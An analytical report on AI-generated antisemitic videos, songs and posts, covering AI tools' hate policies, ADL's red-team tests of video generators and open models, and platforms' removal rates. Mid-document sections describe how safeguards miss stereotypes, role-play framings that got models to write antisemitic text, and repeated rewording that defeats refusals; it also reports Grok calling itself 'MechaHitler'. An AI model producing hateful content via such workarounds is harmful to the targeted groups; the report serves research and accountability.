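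These studies measure the effect of a whole network or a stream of posts, not of one video. Experiments on individuals can isolate the effect of exposure better, though the effects they find are modest or short-term. *Exposure to Hate Speech Increases Prejudice Through Desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) describes a small Polish experiment in which people who repeatedly read hateful comments became less sensitive to them and more prejudiced against the targets. *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on real X feeds, which used a browser extension to show volunteers more or fewer hostile political posts for ten days. Their feelings about the opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale.

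None of this research concerns AI-generated videos or was designed to measure hostility to Jews, but it does make it hard to defend the claim that online hate has no effect offline. The Russian results also suggest that view counts are a poor guide to the danger, since a video might do much more harm among a few thousand people who already share its message than among a million indifferent viewers. Researchers could use the same kind of browser extension to show some volunteers fewer antisemitic videos, then compare their attitudes with those of other volunteers. Violence is too rare for such an experiment to measure, so evidence about attacks will probably have to come from outages and other accidents.

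## Why do AI tools produce this content despite their own rules?

CyberWell blames the problem partly on AI companies' rules, which it considers too vague about hate. This criticism is mostly fair, but the wording of the rules seems to make little difference to what the tools produce. A rule has an effect only if software recognises that a request or result is hateful, which is difficult for much of the material in CyberWell's dataset.

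### The rules on hate

CyberWell complains that the tools' rules for users, apart from Suno's, don't clearly define protected groups (people who share a characteristic such as religion or race) or explain what hatred of them looks like. For example, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, mention hate only in a ban on "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence", which, read literally, doesn't cover a cartoon of a Jewish man chasing coins. OpenAI's summary of the November changes, *We're updating our Usage Policies*, lists none that concern hate.

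Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is broader. It bans "hatred or hate speech" as well as insults and incitement to violence, but also names no groups. Google promised "clear examples" of banned conduct when it announced the current version in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. It mentioned phishing, malware and intimate images made without consent, but the policy has no examples of hate speech. Google also allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work. CyberWell fears these exceptions will lead to inconsistent decisions, but without them a teacher couldn't make a film about Nazi propaganda.

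CyberWell's praise for Suno is already somewhat out of date. Suno's *Community Guidelines* (2025) barred promoting hatred "based on race, religion, gender, sexuality, or other protected characteristics". In August, Suno replaced them with its *Community Guidelines* (2026), whose main page bans hate speech without that list and refers users to more detailed policies. Suno's chief executive, Shulman (2026), wrote in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* that the company wanted rules that were easier to understand. Most of what he wrote about misuse concerned copyright and fraud.

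CyberWell's review of the companies' rules leaves out xAI, although people used Grok to make some of the posts. xAI has the weakest rules on hate of the four. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which xAI publishes under its new name, doesn't mention hate or protected groups. It does ban promoting critical harm to human life, as well as content that is illegal in the relevant country. A video celebrating a massacre of Jews would break the first rule, but a caricature of a greedy Jew would probably break neither in the United States, where it is legal.

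Adobe, which makes design software, has more specific rules that refer to protected characteristics and give examples of banned content, including slurs and Holocaust denial. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for software developers, defines hate by eight characteristics, including religion and ethnicity. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups" among the instructions in the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. CyberWell's complaint is therefore right about OpenAI's rules for users, but OpenAI's guidance for developers and models is more specific.

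Clearer rules would help users report videos or appeal against bans, but they are less likely to change what the tools make. Suno's rules already named religion in June 2025, when a user made the song about Tel Aviv with it. An even more explicit rule failed at xAI, though for a different harm. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported in early January that Grok had made sexualised images of minors, which xAI's policy forbade. After widespread criticism, xAI introduced technical blocks on editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The company was able to restrict the tool within about two weeks once it decided to.

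### How the safeguards work and fail

Safeguards begin in training, when developers can remove hateful pictures and captions from a model's training data. They can also have people rate the model's answers, then adjust the model to favour the kinds of answers the raters preferred, including refusals. This second method suits models that answer in words. A video generator turns a description into pictures, so a refusal usually comes from a separate model or filter that reads the request first.

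A model can also learn stereotypes in training, because some of the pictures it learns from are caricatures of groups of people. The campaign group Ekō found in *OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025) that Sora 2 portrayed Black boys as armed or aggressive even when the prompt hadn't mentioned race. If a model had learned to associate Jews with money in the same way, a user could get an antisemitic video without asking for one.

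The next safeguard is software that checks the prompt for banned words or tries to infer what the user wants. Suno tells users that a song may not generate if it includes derogatory terms, but also that its checks miss some songs and that it relies on other users to report them. Many antisemitic jokes contain no derogatory terms. In *Antisemitic AI-Generated Videos Flood OpenAI's New Sora 2 App* (2025), Swindle describes a clip that began as a woman in an apartment full of soda. Another user asked Sora to replace her with a rabbi and fill the home with coins. The original clip was harmless and the request contained no insult, so a filter would have had to predict the finished scene and detect the stereotype about Jews and money.

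Some tools then check the finished video. When OpenAI launched the Sora app, it said it examined several frames of each video and a transcript of the audio. This check has a better chance than the first because the scene now exists, but the software still has to interpret it. OpenAI's public moderation tool for developers can detect violence in both text and images, but hate only in text. It gives any picture submitted without text a score of zero for hate. OpenAI doesn't say that Sora used this tool, and Sora may well have had a better one. Still, a stereotype is harder to detect in a picture than blood, because recognizing it depends on what the viewer already knows. A transcript records words but not a tune, so it would miss "Hava Nagila" in the video of the squirrel robbing a bank.

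OpenAI also scanned the Sora app's own feed automatically, while human reviewers concentrated on the "highest-impact harms". These safeguards missed obvious cases. A clip of a Hasidic man diving for a coin tossed by two football players had nearly 11,000 likes by October 17, 2025, less than three weeks after the launch. In a test published that November, Ekō's researchers signed up as teenagers, and within minutes the feed recommended antisemitic caricatures, including videos of Orthodox Jews fighting over money. Hate may have been a lower priority, since OpenAI's launch statement gave sexual material, terrorist propaganda and the promotion of self-harm as examples of what it blocked.

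Adding more checks helps less when they tend to miss the same videos. A joke with no slur, no blood and no famous name that passes one check is likely to pass the others for the same reason. If three checks each missed a tenth of hateful videos and their mistakes were unrelated, only one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) would pass all three. Because their mistakes overlap, more would get through.

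Sometimes the company itself causes the failure. In July 2025, after an upgrade, Grok promoted an antisemitic conspiracy theory about Hollywood. It also called itself "MechaHitler", according to JTA's *ADL says bots can be tricked into antisemitism* (2025). In an apology that Swindle quotes, xAI blamed an update that had left Grok open to influence from extremist posts on X for 16 hours, and said the underlying language model was not the cause. A tool that passes a safety test can therefore behave quite differently after its maker changes the software around the model.

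### The Anti-Defamation League's test of video tools

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, describes the most relevant test of video generators in *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*. Its analysts wrote 50 prompts and tried them between August 11 and October 6, 2025, on four tools: Google's Veo 3, OpenAI's Sora 1, Hedra's Character-3, and Sora 2, which OpenAI released during the test. Some prompts used the phrases or symbols of known extremist groups, while others used coded references, for example to Holocaust denial or conspiracy theories.

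Sora 2 refused 30 of the 50 prompts, Veo 3 refused ten, Hedra's model refused two and Sora 1 refused none. Together, the four tools accepted 158 of 200 requests, or 79%. ADL announced the results in a news release, *New AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic and Hateful Content* (2025), with the figure "at least 40 percent of the time", which was the acceptance rate for Sora 2, the strictest tool.

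All four tools made a video of a visibly Jewish man operating a machine that controls the weather, a reference to a conspiracy theory. All but Sora 2 also made one of a Jewish man with fangs drinking blood. The second failure is harder to excuse, because the prompt explicitly said the man was Jewish and the blood libel is among the oldest antisemitic myths. ADL reasonably argued that basic testing should have caught it.

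Another result seems better explained by a failure to recognize a name. All four tools drew a cartoon child in a shirt praising "764", a network that sexually exploits children. Sora 2 added speech in which the child called 764 a lucky number, apparently because it treated the name as an ordinary number. A company can fix that kind of mistake by adding the name to a list, provided somebody tells it about the network.

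The results are also the best evidence that the wording of rules matters little. OpenAI had the same usage policies for both versions of Sora and didn't revise them until after the test, but one version refused 30 prompts and the other refused none. Hedra banned "offensive subject matter" and discrimination against groups, but its tool accepted 48 of the 50 prompts. When Veo 3 refused a prompt, it typically referred the user to guidelines that included a rule about false information causing harm to health, safety or finances, which has little relevance to caricatures.

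OpenAI had already seen some of the prompts, because ADL had shared them after testing an earlier version of Sora. Sora 2 refused several of these, an encouraging sign that OpenAI acted on the complaint. But Sora 2's score may overstate how well it handles prompts OpenAI hasn't seen.

ADL's specialists chose the 50 prompts to cover known extremist themes, so they weren't a random sample of hateful requests. Even with a random sample of that size, Sora 2's true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. ADL also gives no separate figure for the antisemitic prompts. The test counted refusals, not hateful videos, and some results only loosely resembled the request. Sora 1 couldn't produce sound, so it couldn't include a spoken line that referred to the Christchurch mosque shootings.

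ADL's 50 prompts included no harmless ones for comparison, which is a more serious omission. A tool that refused every request mentioning Jews would have scored 100%, even though it would also have refused harmless requests, such as one for a video about a synagogue. The test therefore can't show how much of Sora 2's advantage came from better judgement and how much from greater caution.

### Contrived prompts and newer tests

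A later ADL study reported in December 2025 that users could "easily" manipulate 17 open-source models, which anyone can download, into writing antisemitic or dangerous text. JTA, a Jewish news agency, raised a different objection to this study, saying that the prompts sounded far from easy. One put a question about Jews and money inside an invented family emergency, and another asked the model to write as a prejudiced novelist in eighteenth-century Germany. Few people would need such a story to get a hateful paragraph, since they could write one themselves.

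One of the more realistic prompts asked for the addresses of synagogues and nearby gun shops in Dayton, Ohio, and the open models gave what ADL considered dangerous responses in 44% of cases. ADL scored each model out of 100 for how well it resisted the prompts, and the open models ranged from 57 for Google's Gemma-3 to 84 for Microsoft's Phi-4. ADL also tested two of OpenAI's closed models. GPT-4o scored 94, but the newer GPT-5 scored 75, below the best open model.

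ADL's chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, argued that weak safeguards leave models open to "exploitation by bad actors". Even a tool that refuses most hateful requests can be exploited by someone who keeps rewording them. If a tool refuses a share r of these requests, and each new wording has an independent chance of success, at least one of k attempts will succeed with probability 1 − rᵏ. At Sora 2's refusal rate of 60%, that probability is 78% for three attempts and 92% for five. Real attempts are less independent, because a tool that recognises the idea will refuse most versions of it. But a propagandist needs only one good video, because other people can then copy it.

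The objection is weaker against the video test, whose prompts directly described the scenes ADL wanted to see, much as ordinary users' prompts do. Many of CyberWell's examples also look as if they came from simple requests. Elaborate prompts show what a determined person can get a tool to produce. Counting accidental or casual misuse would require prompts from ordinary users, which the companies have but outsiders generally don't.

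Tests from 2026 provide less evidence about antisemitic video. OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that Grok did worst of six leading models in ADL's January index. The index measured how well chatbots detect and counter antisemitic and extremist content, not whether they refuse to make images of it. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), a review by an American group that rates media for families, covered Grok's images and videos as well as its chat. It rated the overall risk "Unacceptable" and described the content moderation as failing, but it was a general product review, not a study of antisemitism.

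The evidence on music is older. ADL's *GAI Music Creation Tool Suno Has Been Weaponized to Promote Hate* describes a large collection of hateful songs that people had made with Suno. According to TechCrunch's *AI music generators allegedly used to create hateful songs*, Suno and its rival Udio filtered out common slurs, but users had found ways around the filters. Shulman writes that Suno now uses outside technology to screen lyrics for possible copyright violations. It could presumably screen them as carefully for hatred of Jews, although a database of existing songs won't help detect newly written abuse.

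No public test on the scale of ADL's seems to exist for the video, image and music generators in use at the end of 2026, and the companies' rules may discourage one. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing". xAI forbids adversarial prompting, and it also bans circumventing safeguards, except by official testers and people with its written consent. Companies have a legitimate reason for such rules, because an attacker can always claim to be a researcher. But an organisation that repeated ADL's test without permission could now lose its accounts, so the public depends more on tests that the companies allow.

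### The end of Sora

OpenAI discontinued Sora in March 2026. CyberWell's report attributes this to business reasons, but the news release implied, without evidence, that misuse was the cause, and Ynet repeated this. The Algemeiner's *Sam Altman Shuts Down OpenAI's Sora* mentions the antisemitic videos on the app, but that doesn't prove they were the reason for the shutdown.

The timing also favours the business explanation. Complaints about antisemitic videos were prominent in October 2025, and OpenAI's spokesperson responded that teams monitored trends and adjusted the safeguards. The company kept the app open for another five months. Its reported wish to use the computing power for new models is enough to explain the closure. Misuse may have contributed indirectly, since moderating a video app costs money and bad publicity makes it less attractive to keep, but this is a much weaker claim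 than the one in the news release.

Sora's closure removed a tool that many people had used to make the greed videos on TikTok, and a feed where users could see and alter what others had made. It did not affect videos that people had already downloaded. The "promised 3,000 years ago" video, the Tel Aviv song and the fake election video, all among the best-known items in CyberWell's report, came from other tools.

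Sora 2, which OpenAI has closed, was the strictest of the four tools that ADL tested. In 2025, Veo 3 refused only a third as many of ADL's prompts as Sora 2 did, though Google may have tightened it since. CyberWell's data can't show whether Sora 2 users switched to Veo 3, because its collection ended in February 2026, a month before the closure.

Closing an AI tool has a limited effect because people can still use open-weight models. Their makers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately. The makers can't check the prompts or results, and can't withdraw copies people already have. Only the safeguards from training remain, and a skilled user can weaken those by training the model further. ADL's study of 17 open-weight models examined text, so it doesn't show how freely open video models produce antisemitic content.

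For now, commercial services probably matter more than open-weight models for this kind of post. Running a good video model at home takes an expensive computer and some patience, which is a lot of trouble for a casual joke. All the tools CyberWell names are commercial services, although its analysts could identify those more easily because some leave a visible watermark. Stricter safeguards on a few popular services could therefore prevent many casual posts, while doing little to stop a committed propagandist who runs an open-weight model.

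## What do the platforms' rules say, and how much did they remove?

The four companies behind the five platforms all prohibit hatred of Jews, and none exempts posts made with AI. CyberWell argues that the companies with the most explicit rules on AI-generated hate also remove the most of it. Its figures fit that argument, but they fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that some companies remove more antisemitic posts of every kind, especially when an organisation like CyberWell reports them.

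### Rules on AI-generated content

TikTok has the most explicit rule. CyberWell quoted it in May 2026 as prohibiting anything that breaks TikTok's guidelines, including those on hate speech, "even if it's AI-generated". Users must label realistic AI-generated scenes and people. TikTok also bans some AI content even when it is labelled, including imitations of authoritative sources and invented crisis events. Those bans could cover several of CyberWell's examples, whether or not they were judged antisemitic. The fake breakfast-television segment imitates a news programme, and the picture of a Bondi Beach victim having blood painted on his face invents part of a real crisis. These two posts were on Instagram and Facebook, however, so Meta's rules apply to them.

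Meta and YouTube require users to disclose that they used AI. In a 2024 announcement about labels, Meta said that it removes posts that violate its standards whether or not they are AI-generated. Both companies put these provisions outside their main content rules.

X prohibits misleading media that could cause widespread confusion on public issues, endanger public safety or do serious harm. On March 3, 2026, days after the war with Iran began, X added a penalty for users who post AI images of armed conflict without disclosing that they used AI. They lose their place in its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days, and permanently if they do it again. This penalty doesn't affect users who earn nothing from X or those who disclose their use of AI, however hateful the image.

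This mix of rules is fairly typical. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the published rules of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Just over two thirds of the platforms explicitly addressed AI-generated content, mostly by extending their existing rules to it or by requiring disclosure. The others relied on their general rules.

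Hate rules that don't mention AI therefore still apply to AI-generated posts. A rule against caricatures, for example, covers a caricature whether a person or a model drew it. So TikTok's clause only forbids hateful posts that its hate rules already forbade. The clause may still be useful, since it leaves moderators less room to treat an invented character as a special case.

Disclosure rules concern how someone made a post, not its content. The video of the squirrel robbing a bank was correctly labelled as AI-generated but was still antisemitic. An unlabelled, realistic AI video of an ordinary synagogue service would break TikTok's labelling rule without insulting anyone.

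### What counts as hate on each platform

Meta sorts hateful content into two levels of severity, according to *Tech-giganternes manglende moderation af antisemitisk indhold* (2026), a study by AKVAH, the Danish Jewish community's unit for recording antisemitic incidents. The more serious level includes comparisons of people to animals (Meta's example is Jews and rats), Holocaust denial, and claims that Jews control financial, political or media institutions. The less serious level includes claims that a group is dishonest, criminal, useless or ugly.

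None of the examples that AKVAH quotes mentions greed. A video of a Jewish man running after coins doesn't clearly match any of them, although one in which he steals the coins could count as an allegation of criminality. A moderator might also apply Meta's general ban on harmful stereotypes, which Meta defines as dehumanising comparisons that people have historically used to attack, intimidate or exclude a group. Meta defines Holocaust denial as denying, doubting or minimising the genocide, the number of victims or the methods of killing, but a cartoon can mock all three without disputing any of them. The posts that CyberWell found still online on Facebook and Instagram mainly portrayed Jews as greedy or mocked the Holocaust, and these gaps in the wording may help explain why they stayed up.

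CyberWell says that Meta and TikTok both explicitly prohibit Holocaust denial and classic antisemitic stereotypes. YouTube covers both under broader rules on harmful stereotypes and on denying violent events. X names Holocaust denial in its abuse and harassment policy, but CyberWell found in 2025 that X allowed posts casting doubt on well-documented facts about the Holocaust as long as they didn't explicitly target Jews.

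TikTok's hate rules go further than the other platforms' in two ways, neither specific to AI. According to CyberWell, only TikTok clearly covers mockery of victims when the post doesn't target an identifiable person. TikTok is also the only platform whose rules address claims that Jews caused a disaster or staged an attack on themselves. Both provisions matter here because the dataset contains many invented characters and false stories about attacks.

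TikTok and X can also leave a post up but show it to fewer people. When AKVAH reported a TikTok video claiming that prisoners at Auschwitz had a cinema, pools and cafés, TikTok kept it out of the recommended feed but left it on the platform. That was lenient for something so close to Holocaust denial. The feed restriction also works imperfectly, because TikTok repeatedly recommended antisemitic videos to AKVAH's account once the account started looking for them.

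### Meta's changes in January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it was relaxing some of its rules on insults, most visibly those about gender and immigration, and limiting its automated searches to illegal material and the most serious violations. It would generally act on lesser violations only after someone reported the post. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, called this a "trade-off" between catching hateful content and accidentally removing innocent people's posts, according to The Forward's *Moderation cuts leave most extremist antisemitic content on Instagram unchecked, ADL finds*. CyberWell and the World Jewish Congress were among the critics.

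Meta kept many of its prohibitions on content about Jews. AKVAH ran its tests between August and December 2025, and the rules it quotes still ban Holocaust denial and claims of Jewish control. For antisemitic posts, the change in enforcement therefore probably mattered more than the change in wording.

CyberWell's removal rate for Meta nevertheless rose from 49.5% in 2024 to 57.3% in 2025. (CyberWell gives the increase as 10.3 percentage points, but its figures differ by 7.8.) This is probably because CyberWell mainly tracks what happens to posts after it has found them. If Meta searches less for hateful posts but still acts on reports from trusted flaggers such as CyberWell, CyberWell's removal rate won't fall. More of the hateful posts that no trusted flagger reports would stay up, but CyberWell's statistics don't include those posts.

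### How much did each company remove?

CyberWell publishes percentages for each company, which can be used to calculate the number of posts. The last two columns of the table come from CyberWell's annual report for 2025 and show each company's removal rate for antisemitic posts in general, and the number of AI-generated posts it would have removed at that rate.

| Company | AI posts | Removed | Removal rate | Rate for antisemitic posts, 2025 | Removals expected at 2025 rate |
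|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 110 | 97 | 88.2% | 88.8% | 98 |
| Meta | 115 | 77 | 67.0% | 57.3% | 66 |
| YouTube | 57 | 16 | 28.1% | 34.2% | 19 |
| X | 25 | 5 | 20.0% | 29.5% | 7 |
| All | 307 | 195 | 63.5% | 52.5% | 190 |

That leaves 112 posts online: 41 on YouTube, 38 on Meta's platforms, 20 on X and 13 on TikTok. YouTube hosted less than a fifth of the posts in the dataset but more than a third of those still online.

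The overall removal rate of 63.5% is 11 points higher than CyberWell's 2025 average of 52.53%. CyberWell rightly warns against reading much into this, noting that the AI dataset has fewer posts from X, which removes little, and more violent posts, which platforms remove more readily. It doesn't work out how much either factor contributed.

The mix of platforms accounts for nearly all of the gap. X supplied 37% of the posts in the 2025 data but only 8.1% of the AI posts. If each company had removed AI posts at exactly its 2025 rate, the overall rate would have been

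(110 × 0.8881 + 115 × 0.5731 + 57 × 0.3417 + 25 × 0.2946) / 307 ≈ 62.0%.

About 9.5 of the 11 points come from which platforms the posts were on, and only 1.5 from companies removing a larger share of posts. The result is similar without X. The other companies removed 190 of 282 AI posts (67.4%), compared with a combined rate of about 66% for 2025.

Even that small improvement depends on how CyberWell calculated its 2025 average. The calculation without X assumes that 52.53% is the share of all posts removed, as the AI report implies. But a simple average of the four companies' rates, ignoring how many posts each hosted, is 52.44%, close enough to suggest that CyberWell may have used roughly this method. If it did, the comparable figure for AI posts is 50.8%, a slight decline instead of an improvement.

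TikTok removed 88.2% of AI-generated antisemitic posts and 88.8% of antisemitic posts in general, a difference of less than one post. Only Meta improved on its 2025 rate, removing 11 more posts than that rate would predict. This is slightly more than chance alone would usually produce in a sample of 115, but it could be because Meta hosted more of the violent posts than any other company. YouTube removed about three fewer posts than its 2025 rate would predict, and X about two fewer.

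CyberWell later said, in a November 2026 news release, that removal rates in its AI study "exceeded 67 percent". The report's overall rate is 63.5%. The 67.4% rate for the platforms other than X would fit the release's description, and Meta's 67% would nearly fit, but a reader of the release would take the figure for the overall result.

### A possible problem with the comparison

The footnotes of CyberWell's annual report give a further reason to doubt that platforms handled AI posts well. The 2025 rates in the table cover all the antisemitic posts that CyberWell verified, but the rates were higher for posts it had escalated to the companies as breaches of their rules: 92.6% at TikTok, 76.6% at Meta, 36.8% at YouTube and 32.5% at X.

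The two sets of rates imply that CyberWell did not escalate every post. Escalated posts made up at most 75% of the Facebook and Instagram total (57.3 divided by 76.6), a share they would reach only if Meta removed none of the rest. The remaining posts, at least a quarter of the total, were ones that CyberWell found antisemitic but didn't escalate, perhaps because it judged that they broke no rule.

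In the AI report, CyberWell doesn't say how many of the 307 posts it escalated. That number would settle whether platforms removed AI-generated posts less often than other posts CyberWell reported. If CyberWell escalated all 307, the higher rates are the right comparison, and at those rates platforms would have removed 71% of the posts. They removed 63.5%, which would be noticeably less often than for other reported posts. If CyberWell escalated about the same proportion as in the rest of its work, platforms treated the AI posts much like any others.

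### Violent posts and the rest

When CyberWell checked, platforms had removed 89 of the 102 posts that called for or justified violence against Jews (87.3%) and 106 of the other 205 posts (51.7%).

The large share of violent posts in the AI dataset raised its overall removal rate. If that share had been 15.7%, as in CyberWell's general data for 2025, and platforms had still removed violent and other posts at the same respective rates, the overall rate would have been about 57%. The larger share of violent posts would therefore account for roughly six of the 11 percentage points by which the AI dataset's removal rate exceeds the 2025 average.

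The six points can't simply be added to the 9.5 from the mix of platforms, because the two effects overlap. A violent post on TikTok had a good chance of removal both because it was violent and because it was on TikTok. But together the two effects make it unlikely that platforms were better at removing antisemitism because it was AI-generated, and platforms may even have been somewhat worse at removing it. A table of violent and other posts for each company would show whether they were. CyberWell has the data for such a table but didn't include one.

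### Do explicit AI rules explain the differences?

CyberWell says that the higher removal rates at TikTok and Meta "likely" reflect their more explicit policies on AI-generated content. Four companies are too few to test that. Even if explicit policies made no difference, the two companies that have them would have the two highest removal rates by chance one time in six.

CyberWell's grouping of the platforms is also debatable. It groups Meta with TikTok when it explains the removal rates, but in its summary of the rules it groups Meta with YouTube, as a company whose AI provisions are outside its core policies. If Meta belongs with YouTube, TikTok is the only platform that supports CyberWell's explanation.

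The companies' removal rates rank in the same order for antisemitic posts in general. In 2025, TikTok removed the largest share, followed by Meta, YouTube and X. Most of those posts were presumably not made with AI. A rule about AI can't explain why TikTok removes more typed comments and ordinary videos than X does, or why TikTok's removal rate for all antisemitic posts rose from 65.1% in 2024 to 88.8% in 2025.

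A fairer test is to compare each company's removal rate for AI posts with its rate for antisemitic posts in general. If explicit AI rules help, TikTok and Meta should have higher rates for AI posts, and YouTube and X should not. Meta's rate was about ten points higher, YouTube's six points lower and X's nine points lower, which gives CyberWell's theory some support. But TikTok, which has the clearest rule, did no better on AI posts, though at almost 89% it had little room to improve. The figures for YouTube and X are also very uncertain because they come from samples of 57 and 25 posts. YouTube's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 41%, and X's from 9% to 39%. Both ranges include the 2025 rates.

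X's record suggests that enforcement can change a lot without a new rule about AI. X removed 54.2% of the antisemitic posts in CyberWell's data in 2024, more than Meta did, but only 29.5% in 2025. CyberWell links the drop to X's growing reliance on limiting posts' visibility, which it says often happened after a post had already spread widely.

CyberWell has better evidence for a related claim, that naming a particular kind of *antisemitism* in the rules helps get it removed. In 2025, platforms removed 59% of posts about Jewish world domination, which all of them define as a violation. They removed 50% of posts that blamed Jews for disasters and other events, and 37% of posts claiming that Jews had attacked themselves. Most platforms' rules don't mention either of these narratives. This fits the claim, but the narratives also differ in other ways. For example, a moderator can recognise a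 claim that Jews run the world without following the news, but may need to know what happened to judge a claim that an attack was staged.

If that theory is right, TikTok's success with AI posts is probably due more to its broader hate rules than to its AI clause. Its bans on mocking victims and on blaming Jews for attacks apply directly to some of the formats in the dataset. The AI clause mostly makes clear that these bans still apply to AI content.

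### Who reports a post makes a large difference

Once CyberWell could send its 2025 posts through the priority channel, YouTube's removal rate for Holocaust denial and distortion rose from 30.8% in 2024 to 58.3%. Its removal rate for all antisemitic posts nearly doubled, from 17.5% to 34.2%. CyberWell attributes the overall increase to its new status, not to a change in YouTube's standards.

ADL's *Online Antisemitism* describes a 2024 experiment that isolates the effect better because the same posts went through both channels. ADL's researchers collected 391 posts containing antisemitic conspiracy theories or using "Zionist" as a slur, and kept the 195 they judged suitable. They first reported these to five platforms from ordinary accounts. A week later, they sent their direct contacts at the companies any posts that remained untouched or only partly restricted.

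In each of the two categories, three of the five platforms did nothing about the ordinary reports. Facebook did best, removing 13.3% of the posts that used "Zionist" as a slur. Most platforms took meaningful action only after the second, escalated report. The companies' specialists evidently agreed that some of these posts broke the rules, so something other than the rules explains why the ordinary reports of those posts failed. The test was a little hard on the platforms, since ADL didn't count action taken after the first week, even when escalation couldn't have caused it. The test also covered at most a few dozen posts per platform in each category.

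The outcome of an ordinary report can also depend on which form the user fills in. AKVAH used new accounts to report 116 comments on Facebook and 118 comments and videos on TikTok. It reported some as breaches of the platform's rules and some as illegal under Danish law, which punishes threatening or degrading a group because of its religion or ethnic origin. Facebook removed 10 of the 94 comments reported as rule-breaking (11%) but 17 of the 36 reported as illegal (47%). TikTok removed 24 of the 95 items reported as rule-breaking (25%) and 21 of the 25 reported as illegal (84%).

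Part of that gap exists because AKVAH reported the worst posts as illegal. But it reported 14 of the Facebook comments twice, first for breaking Facebook's rules and then as illegal. Facebook left all 14 up after the first report and removed nine after the second. A second reviewer might have reversed a few of the decisions anyway, but probably not as many as nine. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content once they know about it, which gives them a reason to take reports of illegal content more seriously.

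Few users will report comments as illegal, though it is more effective than using the ordinary form, because it takes more work. On Facebook, it took 16 clicks instead of eight, and AKVAH had to cite the relevant section of Danish law and explain how the comment broke it. On TikTok, it took 12 clicks instead of five, though naming the law was optional.

AKVAH's results also give reason to doubt that platforms miss mainly coded messages. On Facebook, 84% of the reported comments were openly antisemitic, while on TikTok 71% of the reported material relied on images, emojis or code. TikTok still removed a larger share of what was reported, and AKVAH found no clear pattern in what either platform took down. TikTok removed a comment that used a flame and a juice carton to call for burning Jews, while Facebook left up explicit statements.

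In January and February 2026, ADL researchers used Instagram's standard reporting system to flag 150 accounts and 103 posts linked to white supremacist networks, terrorist organisations and sellers of Nazi merchandise. Instagram removed 11 of the accounts and eight of the posts, or 7.5% of the total, according to Jewish Insider (2026). In 20 cases, Instagram said it didn't have the capacity to review the report. Not all of this material was about Jews, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Meta's 67% removal rate in CyberWell's dataset. But support for terrorist groups is among the things Meta most clearly forbids, so one would expect a higher removal rate for it.

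### The European and American counts

The World Jewish Congress published a larger study in August 2026. Members of Jewish communities across Europe used an app to submit 754 antisemitic posts between February 2025 and April 2026, and noted whether they had also reported each post to the platform. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that 613 of the posts were still online when researchers checked in May 2026, so 141 (18.7%) were gone.

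Reporting a post seemed to make no difference to whether platforms removed it. In *Social Media Fails to Curb Rising Antisemitism*, Vilches Arguello (2026) found that they had removed 19.5% of the posts that users had flagged and 18.2% of those they hadn't. She also wrote that all 613 remaining posts had stayed up "despite being reported", but many of them had been reported only to the World Jewish Congress, not to the platform.

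The comparison probably understates the effect of user reports. Users had flagged 76% of the 259 posts from Facebook, which removed only 13.9% of its posts. The published rates imply that users flagged about 290 posts in total, so Facebook accounted for roughly two thirds of them. TikTok removed 70.6% of its flagged posts and 64.4% of all its posts, so its removal rate for unflagged posts must have been below 64.4%. Reports may therefore have helped on some platforms even though the overall figures are almost equal. Other people could also have reported the posts counted as "unflagged".

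Still, no plausible correction would bring 19% close to CyberWell's 63.5%. Some of the gap comes from which posts were included. TikTok supplied 35.8% of CyberWell's AI dataset but only 9.7% of the European one, and the European submissions included many posts that platforms may not prohibit. Platforms removed 5.2% of the posts classified as Israel-related antisemitism and none of the 28 that compared Israeli policy with Nazism. Such comparisons are antisemitic under Example 10 of the IHRA definition but don't necessarily break a platform's rules.

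Violent posts are a better comparison because every platform bans them. Israel National News (2026) reported that 151 of 232 posts inciting harm were still online in May, so platforms had removed 35% of them, compared with about 11% of all other posts. In both studies, platforms removed violent posts at a higher rate than other posts, but in CyberWell's dataset they removed 87% of the violent posts. The posts still online in the European study included six copies of an official Islamic State publication calling for attacks on synagogues. Users had reported all six to Facebook.

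StopAntisemitism, an American campaign group, got results between these extremes. For *Hate Hosted Here* (2026), the group sent TikTok, Meta and X weekly reports, usually with several examples from one account, from July 2025 to July 2026. TikTok acted on 156 of 324 posts (48%), Instagram on 70 of 175 (40%) and X on 46 of 263 (17.5%), according to The Jewish Press' *Report Finds TikTok Has Best Response to Antisemitism, Then Instagram, X* (2026). X often replied that a post was political speech. One such post wished strength to Hamas and other groups that "fight Zionists".

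These percentages are far lower than CyberWell's for TikTok and Meta, but that may be partly because StopAntisemitism counted action on a post only if the account remained active. It counted banned accounts separately, and TikTok banned 24 of the 49 accounts that StopAntisemitism reported. If the 156 posts exclude those that disappeared along with a banned account, and each account had about the same number of reported posts, then around 97% of the posts reported to TikTok were restricted or gone. The same calculation gives about 73% for Instagram and 30% for X. These rates are close to CyberWell's for escalated posts in 2025, but they depend on one interpretation of a loosely worded definition.

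Organisations also disagree about how to count a post that a platform hides but doesn't delete. CyberWell counts it as still online, ADL gave X half credit for it in 2024, and StopAntisemitism counts it as action. X hides posts this way more often than other platforms do, so its score depends more on which organisation's method is used. All three organisations still found X's enforcement weak.

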